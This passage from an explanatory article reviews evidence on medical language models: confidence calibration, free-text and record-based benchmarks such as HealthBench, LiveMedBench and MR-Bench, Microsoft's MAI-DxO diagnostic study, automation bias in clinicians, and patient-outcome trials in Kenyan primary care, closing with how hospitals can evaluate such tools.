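*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) takes that approach with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max and a DeepSeek model. In five of 40 cases, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement when the case contained a contradiction, while the other three models stayed correct. Emotional language also affected GPT-5 most, lowering its score on the study's own index from 6.53 to 3.98. But all four models remained good at recognising urgent cases, and changed only about 5 percent of those judgements. Sensitivity to wording therefore depends on the model and the task. Forty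 cases are too few to rank the models with much confidence, but they do show that a model with excellent exam scores can abandon a correct answer because of how a case is described.

### Does a model know when it is right?

A doctor who knows a subject usually also knows the limits of that knowledge. The corresponding property in a model is calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent of them are correct.

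Omar, Agbareia and colleagues tested this in twelve models from 2024 and earlier in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*. They took 655 questions from 2023 examinations in internal medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, psychiatry, paediatrics and general surgery, and had GPT-4 reword each one twice, for a total of 1,965. Each model divided 100 percent confidence among the four answer options. These are the results for five of the models.

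| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

The weaker models were badly overconfident, and the last two were slightly more confident when they were wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better, with average confidence close to its accuracy, but that match is of little use by itself. A model that is right 74 percent of the time could achieve a perfect match by reporting 74 percent confidence in every answer, which wouldn't help a user find the wrong ones.

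Users need confidence ratings that clearly separate right answers from wrong ones, and none of the twelve models provided them. GPT-4o had one of the largest gaps between the two, at 5.4 points, but its confidence also varied a lot from question to question. If the ratings follow roughly bell-shaped curves, a randomly chosen right answer from GPT-4o would have a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A hospital that asked doctors to check only the low-confidence answers would miss many of the errors.

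ChatGPT-5 is newer than the models in the table, but its confidence ratings were no better a guide to whether its answers were correct. That result comes from the American neurology study described earlier, whose 107 questions might be too few to detect a weak correlation. Better calibration would also help with the Polish questions, since a model that could tell a poor match from a good one would choose "None of the answers is correct" more often.

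### Older and newer models on the same altered questions

Among the five larger general-purpose models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested, newer ones did better both with and without the answer options. If models had improved only at taking tests, the newer ones would have done better only with the options.

| Model | Released | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 84.5% | 53.4% |
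| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 84.9% | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 88.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | June 2026 | 89.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 89.8% | 65.9% |

From the oldest model to the newest, accuracy rose by five points with the answer options and by more than 12 without them. The models come from different companies, so they differ in more than age, and scores near 90 percent have less room to rise. Even so, these figures are hard to explain by test skill alone. GPT-5.6 Luna also scored 16 points higher on MedQA without the options than Codex did with them in 2022.

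The Polish results are more mixed. When the correct option was missing, Qwen3.5-122B, from 2026, scored 39.1 percent on the specialty examination, while the older and smaller Llama 3.3 scored 8.7 percent. When the models had to name every correct answer, both scored 43.3 percent, although Qwen led by nine points on the original questions. Lasik and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, whose scores might fall less.

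Neither team gave its altered questions to doctors. Human candidates would lose marks too, because they also eliminate options and recognise answers they could not have recalled. These studies therefore cannot show whether the multiple-choice format raises models' scores more than people's. For clinical use, the scores without options matter more than that comparison, because patients do not come with a list of four possible diagnoses.

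## How do models do when the test resembles clinical work?

Language models usually score lower on tests that resemble clinical work than on written examinations. The best published results on the main tests of this kind range from 39 to 83 percent, but those percentages measure different things. Doctors who attempted some of the same diagnostic cases scored lower than the models.

### What an examination item supplies

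The earlier item about Lambert–Eaton syndrome had the relevant findings already picked out. In a clinic, the same man might complain of trouble with the stairs, talk mostly about his back, and never mention his dry mouth unless someone asked. The doctor has to decide what to ask and examine without knowing which findings will matter.

The item also lists five diagnoses, one of which is certain to be right. The test-taker decides only once, whereas a doctor would order tests, wait for the results, revise the diagnosis and then look for an underlying cancer.

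Test designers have tried to add these demands back, usually one or two at a time. Some require free-text answers, some use hospital records in which nobody has picked out the relevant facts, and some release information only when the model requests it.

### Free answers and rubrics

The best-known test with free-text answers is OpenAI's HealthBench. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 39 medical benchmarks, describes it as 5,000 conversations with patients or health professionals. A group of 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries developed 48,562 criteria for grading the replies. Another language model judges which criteria each reply meets.

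Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, use a similar method and give the formula. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and 10, and the score for one case is

> score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

with results below 0 raised to 0. Suppose a rubric for a man with chest pain gives 10 points for sending him to hospital at once, 5 for asking about his medicines and 3 for plain language, and takes away 8 for recommending a drug that is dangerous for him. A reply that sends him to hospital in plain language scores 13/18, or 72 percent. If it also recommends the drug, it scores 5/18, or 28 percent.

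A model could get a rubric score of 60 percent by giving every patient a mediocre reply, or by giving six patients in ten a perfect reply and the rest a dangerous one, so the score isn't the share of patients treated correctly. Because no case can score below 0, a dangerous reply may score no lower than a useless one.

Scores also depend on which model judges the replies. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, had two judges grade a small Qwen model's replies to 500 HealthBench conversations. The model scored 24.7 percent with GPT-4.1, the official judge, and 42.0 percent with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Scores from different judges are not comparable, and even the official judge's scores are better for ranking models than for measuring how good their advice is.

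OpenAI's o3 has the best HealthBench score in the review, at 60 percent. Yan, Ji and colleagues list 52 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 48 percent for GPT-4.1 and 32 percent for GPT-4o. The score nearly doubled between GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and o3, released in April 2025. On a subset of harder conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19 percent and GPT-4o scored zero.

### New cases every week

To limit contamination, Yan, Ji and colleagues collect new cases for LiveMedBench every week from four English- and Chinese-language online communities where verified physicians give advice. Their paper covers 2,756 cases in 38 specialties. Language models extract the patient's story, the question and the physician's advice, then check the advice against published evidence and discard any case where the two conflict. A small model turns the advice in each remaining case into a rubric of about six criteria.

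GPT-5.2 scored highest of 38 models, with 39.2 percent. Grok 4.1 scored 28.3 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 18.3 and MedGemma 27B only 5.9.

These scores probably understate what the models can do. The rubric comes from the advice that physicians wrote in one discussion, so a sound reply that makes different points earns little. Two physicians who checked a sample approved more than 90 percent of the criteria, but a valid criterion can be just one of several reasonable points to make. Scores from the automatic grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, also correlated only moderately (0.54) with the physicians' scores on 50 cases. OpenAI's models did unusually well, and even gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, scored 25.0 percent and beat Gemini 3 Pro. The grader may give higher scores to writing by related models, though the study doesn't test this.

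Contamination explains little of the difference between these scores and examination scores. Of the 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases posted after their training data ended than on the full set. Yan, Ji and colleagues interpret this as a sign of pervasive contamination, but the largest drop was about four points, and newer cases may be harder.

GPT-4.1 classified the 100 worst replies from each of several leading models. It attributed 35 to 48 percent of the failures to neglect of the particular patient's circumstances, such as another illness or a reason to avoid a drug. Gaps in knowledge and invented facts each accounted for 8 percent or less. On cases from January 2026, access to medical literature raised the score of GPT-5.2, the strongest model, by only 0.3 points, which also suggests that it has few gaps in knowledge. The same access raised the score of the much weaker Qwen3-14B by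 almost seven points, so smaller models seem to lack some of the facts.

Even the top models often gave advice without asking for missing information. A standard examination item can't reveal this weakness, because the vignette contains everything the candidate needs.

### Working from hospital records

MedAgentBench tests whether a model can use a hospital's record system. According to Gong and colleagues, it has 300 tasks in a simulated system that holds more than 700,000 pieces of data from Stanford Hospital records. A task might be to find a patient's latest potassium result and order a supplement if the level is low. The best model, Claude 3.5, completed 209 of the tasks (69.7 percent).

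A model can fail such a task by searching the record wrongly, even if its medical reasoning is sound. Claude 3.5 dates from 2024, and developers have since trained models much more heavily to operate software, so the score is a poor guide to what current models would achieve.

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks that use real clinical text in nine languages. Most of the text comes from patient records and case reports, which contain abbreviations and unfinished sentences. The rest comes from online consultations. The tasks include triage, extracting findings, predicting outcomes and assigning billing codes. When the prompts contained no examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest overall score, 44.8 out of 100.

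Adding five solved examples to the prompt raised the scores of 91 of the 95 models. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest score in the study. Five examples can show a model which labels and format a task requires, but they can't teach it much medicine, so part of the low score without examples probably reflects uncertainty about the instructions. The overall score averages different measures over very different tasks, so 55.5 doesn't mean that the model handled 55.5 percent of records correctly.

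Ren and colleagues built MR-Bench from 1,000 hospital admissions in MIMIC-IV, a large American database of anonymised patient records. In one task, the model sees the patient's diagnoses, procedures, history and part of the medication list, and must identify what is missing. Many of the wrong options are drugs known to interact badly with the right one. In the other task, the model chooses the procedures the patient underwent.

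| Model | Medication | Procedures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.4% | 73.8% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.0% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.4% | 69.4% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o | 36.3% | 64.9% | 50.6% |

Both tasks still offer eight fixed options, more than one of which may be right. The official answer is what the hospital's doctors did, which may not have been the only good choice. The admissions also come from four periods, so a model that follows current guidelines could lose marks for rejecting an older treatment. The test is easier than ward work in one respect, because the model receives coded diagnoses, which hospitals usually assign after the patient has left.

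MR-Bench provides a direct check on whether better examination scores carry over to hospital data. In the same study, MedGemma 4B scored 13.5 points higher than its base model on MedQA but 10.2 points lower on MR-Bench. A developer who had looked only at MedQA would have chosen the wrong version for the MR-Bench tasks. However, several medical models built on Llama improved on both.

### Is there a gap between knowledge and practice?

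Gong and colleagues classed 21 of their 39 benchmarks as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as mixed. They report scores of 84 to 90 percent on the knowledge tests and 45 to 69 percent on the practice tests. They conclude that examination scores are misleading proxies for clinical competence and that letting models work without human oversight is not justifiable.

One of the practice tests they rely on is DiagnosisArena, which has 1,113 difficult cases from leading medical journals and requires a free-text diagnosis. The table lists it with the benchmarks described above and gives the best score each source reports.

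| Benchmark | Best reported score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | o3, 60% | Rubric points earned |
| MedAgentBench | Claude 3.5, 69.7% | Tasks completed |
| DiagnosisArena | o3-mini, 45.8% | Correct first diagnoses |
| BRIDGE | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 55.5 | Average of different measures |
| MR-Bench | GPT-5, 64.1% | Accuracy on drugs and procedures |
| LiveMedBench | GPT-5.2, 39.2% | Rubric points earned |

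None of these best scores comes from a model released in 2026. Subtracting them from an examination score doesn't measure a loss of competence, because the units differ. Gong and colleagues have "low certainty" in comparisons across benchmarks, but in their conclusions they present a gap of 39 to 45 points as definitive evidence. They get that range by subtracting only the lowest practice score, 45, from 84 and 90. Subtracting the highest, 69, gives a gap of 15 to 21 points.

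The review's table weakens the contrast further. It lists 78.6 percent for GPT-4 on MedQA, 72.4 percent on MedMCQA, and 69.2 percent for the best model on a set of Spanish examinations. The last figure is slightly below the MedAgentBench score. The practice group also includes a Swedish licensing examination and MedBullets multiple-choice questions. However, many of the practice scores come from newer models, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

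Difficulty may explain much of the rest. The review counts MedXpertQA as a test of knowledge, yet o1 scored only 44.7 percent on its text questions, about the same as o3-mini on DiagnosisArena. Gong and colleagues report that practising physicians averaged 20 percent on the DiagnosisArena cases, less than half o3-mini's score, so a low score on them does not prove that a model is unfit for practice.

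A comparison of formats within one evaluation is better evidence. The review cites research in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82 percent on written vignettes to 62.7 percent when the model had to obtain the information in a conversation with a patient. This 19-point loss is similar to the 18 points that GPT-5.6 Luna lost on MedQA without the answer options. Examination scores therefore overstate performance on more open tasks, but the evidence better supports a loss of about 20 points than one of 40. The conversation study appeared in early 2025, so newer models may lose less.

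### Microsoft's diagnostic panel

The strongest contrary evidence is a study that Microsoft published in *Science* on October 22, 2026. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, had to request information step by step and diagnosed far more cases correctly than the doctors did.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier preprint, introduced the method. Microsoft's researchers took 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them as puzzles for expert discussion. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case and reveals a finding only when asked. The doctor or AI system being tested asks the Gatekeeper questions, orders tests and names a diagnosis when ready. The researchers also estimate the cost of the tests, so ordering every test is a poor strategy.

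In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes their roles. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another chooses up to three tests per round. A third argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for findings that the diagnosis can't explain. A fourth watches the costs, and a fifth checks the work.

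In one case from the paper, a patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums and lost teeth to the patient's stomach bypass and a diet lacking fruit, proposed scurvy, and confirmed it with a vitamin C test.

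Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives the main results. Korean journalist 박's *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026) adds the score of physicians who worked without references.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians with references | Generalist physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard journal cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On more typical cases from American emergency departments, MAI-DxO was right 80 percent of the time and physicians 47 percent.

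The underlying model seems to matter more than the panel. In the preprint, the panel raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 points. If it still adds about that much, the best model alone would get roughly 72 percent of the journal cases right, twice the score of physicians who had references. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), another Chinese report, also attributes much of the improvement to stronger models, with the best results from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

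### Were the doctors given a fair chance?

The preprint reported 85.5 percent for MAI-DxO and 20 percent for 21 physicians. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that the physicians were few, all generalists, and unable to use textbooks or consult colleagues. The *Science* study addresses part of this objection. Textbooks and internet searches raised the physicians' score from 22 to 36 percent, so the restriction mattered, but it accounts for only 14 of the 61 points between them and the system.

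The absence of specialists is a more serious limitation. IT之家 points out that specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard, and that the study included neither. A generalist who suspected a rare disease would refer the patient. On the hard radiology cases described earlier, specialists scored far higher than trainees, so the choice of doctors can determine whether the model or the doctors score higher.

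That objection applies less to the emergency cases because they are more typical of ordinary work. They come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of real emergency visits. Access to it is restricted, so models are less likely to have trained on these cases than on published journal articles. But the official diagnoses presumably come from the hospital's records, so doctors who saw the patients made them. The 47 percent would then partly reflect how much worse physicians do when they can't see or examine the patient. A language model doesn't have this disadvantage, since it works from text anyway.

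The Gatekeeper also reports findings accurately and in words, while real patients forget symptoms, misunderstand questions and leave things out. Someone has already felt the abdomen and read the scan, so the system doesn't have to. Every journal case has a diagnosis that doctors eventually found, so the test never rewards a system for deciding that a worried patient is healthy or that it is safe to wait. The test ends at the diagnosis, so it doesn't cover treatment or its complications.

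The study shows that a good system can choose useful questions and tests in a simulated case, which is more than a multiple-choice score shows. It does not show what happens with real patients, but according to 박, Microsoft has begun a study with them at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

### Counting harm

Most of these tests reward correct answers rather than measure harm. A candidate who picks the right antibiotic gets full marks even if they would have forgotten to stop another drug that interacts with it. Some safety tests, such as NOHARM, count harmful omissions as well as harmful errors, because a model could otherwise score as safe by saying almost nothing.

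LiveMedBench gives some idea of how common omissions are. GPT-5.2 failed 49.6 percent of the completeness criteria, 37.5 percent of the accuracy criteria and 38.2 percent of the safety criteria. These rates have the same weakness as the total score, because the rubric treats one physician's advice as the standard, and many of the omissions would have harmed nobody.

CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark with 2,069 open questions from 26 clinical departments, scores safety separately from effectiveness. Thirty-two specialists developed its 17 safety measures and 13 effectiveness measures. Gong and colleagues write that even leading models get only 40 to 50 percent on its safety-critical scenarios. That range can't describe the leading models, because the study's top safety score is 91.2 percent, from a medical model called MedGPT. The average over six models is 54.7 percent.

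They then compare the 40 to 50 percent with medication error rates of 0.1 to 1 percent in well-run hospitals. That comparison is unfair to the models because hospital error rates count every prescription, most of them routine, while a safety test focuses on situations where mistakes are likely. A fair comparison would test doctors on the same scenarios.

Doctors did do better than models in one test of finding errors. MEDEC uses 3,848 clinical texts, some of which contain a mistake that the model must detect and correct. According to the review, models missed 38 percent of the clinically significant errors that physicians readily identified. This matters for any plan to have a model check doctors' work, although the review doesn't identify the models that missed them, and those tested were released before September 2025.

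## What would justify using a model in clinical care?

The error rate a hospital can accept from a language model depends on the task, the harm an error would do, the chance that someone catches it, and the care patients would get without the model, so no single accuracy figure is enough to justify clinical use. A model that is right 90 percent of the time may be useful for suggesting questions a doctor forgot to ask, but far too unreliable to set insulin doses unsupervised.

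### From wrong answers to harm

To see how these factors combine, suppose clinicians ask a model 1,000 questions and catch 60 percent of its wrong answers. Suppose also that one in five of the errors they miss harms a patient. Both rates are illustrative.

| Model's accuracy | Wrong answers | Missed by clinicians | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 120 | 24 |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 8 |
| 97% | 30 | 12 | About 2 |

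The last column is

> questions × (1 − accuracy) × (1 − share caught) × (share of missed errors that do harm)

Whether two harmful errors per 1,000 questions are acceptable depends on the number of errors clinicians would make on the same questions without the model. The model is an improvement if they would make five, but not if they would make one.

The share of errors that do harm also varies between tasks, and examination scores don't measure it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Japan's medical licensing examinations, which include options that a doctor must never choose. GPT-4 reached a passing score, but language models sometimes chose the forbidden options.

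Researchers in Kenya have measured how often a model gives potentially harmful advice and how often clinicians follow it. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that sends a clinician's notes to GPT-4o and returns feedback. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99 percent of visits, but in 115 visits (7.8 percent) it included a recommendation that the reviewers considered potentially harmful. Clinicians adopted 25 of those 115 recommendations fully and 42 partly, and did not act on the other 48 (42 percent).

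At that rate, clinicians in the example above would miss 17 of the best model's 30 errors instead of 12. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the bad advice. A fair judgement of the tool also has to include the 118 visits in which the reviewers found that its feedback reduced a risk in the clinician's own notes.

### When a better model gets less checking

Clinicians may catch a smaller share of a model's errors as it improves, because people check a tool less carefully when it is usually right. Suppose a hospital replaces a model that is 90 percent accurate with one that is 95 percent accurate. Wrong answers fall from 100 to 50 per 1,000. If clinicians caught 60 percent of the errors before but catch only 20 percent now, they miss 40 errors per 1,000 answers with either model.

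A larger improvement is safer. With a 97 percent model, only 30 errors could get through even if nobody checked its answers. In general, careless checking can cancel an improvement only if the ratio of the new model's errors to the old model's is higher than the share of errors clinicians used to miss. In this example clinicians used to miss 40 percent, so the new model would have to cut errors by more than 60 percent to guarantee that fewer get through than before.

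Trust in AI can make even experts less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy was 82.3 percent with correct suggestions and 45.5 percent with wrong ones.

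Doctors trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. The doctors worked through six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. For one group, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group averaged 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the group with sound advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with faulty advice, these doctors scored about 28 points lower on them. About 70 percent of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors. A current model would give wrong advice in far fewer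 than half of cases, so the trial measures how doctors respond to errors, not how often they would encounter them.

Clinical AI tools offer citations as a safeguard, but citations can make false reliance worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer examination-style questions, first alone and then after seeing a sourced answer from CORA, a retrieval system built on Llama 4. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Over 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

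In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians who saw no support for CORA's answer in its sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92 percent). Those who thought a source supported CORA's answer kept theirs in 8 of 23 (35 percent). By the earlier calculation, if a model is 90 percent accurate and clinicians catch 92 percent of its errors, eight errors per 1,000 answers get through. If a model is 97 percent accurate and they catch 35 percent of its errors, almost 20 get through.

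The rates are based on few decisions, and they may not show the effect of citations alone. A physician who already finds a wrong answer plausible may be more likely to see support for it. The physicians had also committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, which a busy doctor might not do.

Real clinics may differ from these experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in actual consultations that found no sign in doctors' notes that they had copied a pre-consultation chatbot's assessments. This eases the concern about blind acceptance, but it also means that the researchers detected no change in doctors' decisions.

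### Do doctors do better with a model?

In the best-known early trial, giving physicians access to a model that outscored them barely improved their performance. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 American physicians in late 2023 to use either GPT-4 plus their usual resources or the usual resources alone. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

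In later trials, researchers tried to change how doctors use a model. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial that ran in Pakistan from December 2024 to May 2025. All 58 doctors who finished it had received training in AI. Those with a model averaged 71.4 percent, and those without one averaged 42.6 percent.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyse a case separately from the doctor, then list where the two agreed and disagreed and criticise each diagnosis. Seventy American clinicians used this version either before or after forming their own opinion.

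| Trial participants | Without a model | With a model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 US physicians, late 2023 (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| 58 AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, 2024–2025 | 42.6% | 71.4% | About 83% |
| 70 US clinicians, published 2026 | 75% | 85% (model first); 82% (model second) | 87% |

Everett and colleagues attribute their gain to the new way of working, since Goh and colleagues used the same cases and a similar model and found no gain. That explanation is plausible, but the trial had no separate group without AI. The 75 percent comes from the first answers of the clinicians who saw the model second, so some of their improvement may come from looking at the case again.

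In that group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The model also tended to repeat the doctor's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it was given them first, and 3 percent of the time when it was not. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore withhold the doctor's answer from the model.

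The gain in Pakistan was large partly because the doctors without a model scored low. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a similar pattern in a trial with 68 students. Those with a model named the right diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one. Models seem to help the least knowledgeable users most, but those users are also less able to spot a wrong answer.

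Specialists can also benefit from using a model. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of Google's AMIE model, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 percent of its responses. The cardiologists usually noticed these hallucinations, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with the model than without it. The researchers still consider it premature to let such a model work alone.

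None of these diagnostic trials measured whether patients got better. They scored answers or assessments, most of them about written cases.

### What happens when patients ask for themselves

Members of the public find it even harder to use a model's knowledge. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomised 1,298 British adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a web search. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten written scenarios, named possible conditions and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

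When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 percent of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time. Participants with a model did so less than 44.2 percent of the time, which was no better than the control group.

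The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, partly because people didn't mention important symptoms. Even when a model suggested a relevant condition, many participants left it out of their final answer. The models also made errors. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

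Bean and colleagues also checked whether examination questions could have predicted this. They compared each model's score on licensing questions about the same topics as the scenarios with its users' results, and found the two largely uncorrelated. Simulated patients didn't predict the users' results well either, since they did better than the real users and varied less. This is a reason for caution about tests like the Microsoft study, in which another model supplies the findings.

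The three models date from 2024, and a current model might ask better questions. The scenarios were also imaginary, so the trial did not measure anyone's health. But its central result concerns how people and models interact, and a higher examination score would not by itself improve that interaction. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, told the University of Oxford (2026) that AI systems need testing with diverse, real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials.

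### Did patients get better?

The strongest evidence on patients comes from Penda Health's clinics, where clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship, provide most of the care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a new version of AI Consult, a tool that uses an OpenAI model. This version runs in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician must acknowledge a red one before continuing. The study team included employees of Penda and OpenAI.

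Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. By the study's estimate, the tool prevents one diagnostic error every 18 visits and one treatment error every 14. Those figures imply that, without it, reviewers found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half. When errors are this common, even an imperfect model can prevent many of them. But in follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that chance could explain.

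A later randomised trial in the same network used patients' health as its main measure. Between April and July 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) with the AI tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) without it. The unadjusted failure rate was therefore slightly higher with AI, with an odds ratio of about 1.08. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, which means no effect.

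The reversal is possible because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics where most patients were in the AI group, the raw comparison would hide a benefit. The adjustment is sensible, but the effect is not yet established because its direction depends on that adjustment. The researchers conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

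The tool did improve the notes, which were rated higher for diagnosis and treatment plan. A Nigerian study suggests why better notes may not mean healthier patients. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics wrote a care plan and could then revise it after feedback from a model. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans. Physicians at the clinics, who examined and treated the same patients, saw little or no improvement. Feedback can make a record more complete without making the diagnosis more accurate, and a reviewer who sees only the record may not be able to tell whether the diagnosis improved.

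In the Kenyan trial, clinicians also ignored good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged about 92 percent to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The clinicians fully followed 19.5 percent, and the experts considered their response unjustified in 71.6 percent of cases. Clinicians can therefore rely too much on this kind of tool or ignore its good advice, so a safety plan has to include monitoring for both.

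### What a hospital should ask for

A hospital should first define the task, including who will use the model, for which patients, with what information, and what the model must not do. "Supporting clinicians" is too vague to test, but if the task is to warn prescribers when a new drug is unsafe given the patient's kidney results on file, the hospital can count how often the model is right or wrong.

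The next step is to test the model on the hospital's own recent cases. Real notes often contain local shorthand. In the first Kenyan review, GPT-4o read "FGC", the clinics' shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95 percent as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude. Who the patients are matters as much as what the notes contain, so *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) evaluated models on messages from patients covered by Medicaid, the American insurance programme for people on low incomes.

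Small tests can rule out only high error rates. If a model makes no serious errors in *n* cases, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its true rate of serious errors is about 3/*n*. With 100 cases, that limit is about 3 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 cases with no serious errors.

Reviewers also need to be independent. Penda's own quality team examined 100 random cases from the first version of its tool and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could rate. A later panel of physicians found potentially harmful advice in 7.8 percent of its sample. If that were the true rate, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would be about 3 in 10,000, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck. The two teams probably applied different standards, but the panel also looked at only one of the tool's functions, which may explain part of the difference.

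The hospital then needs to compare the model with current practice by having similar clinicians handle similar cases with and without it. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains why it is hard to choose what to measure. Errors in notes are closely tied to the model but may mean little to patients. Deaths matter most, but they have many other causes. In Kenya, detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients. One hospital can't run a trial that large, but it can measure outcomes between these extremes, such as wrong prescriptions that reach a patient or repeat visits within two weeks.

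In a silent trial, the model runs on live cases but nobody treating the patient sees its output. Staff can learn, without risk to patients, how often it would raise an alarm, whether it answers in time, and what it does when a test result is missing. A silent trial can't show how clinicians will react to the output. Penda found in testing that advice delivered when a patient left for the pharmacy came too late, because the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In another test version, dismissing one red alert could trigger the next.

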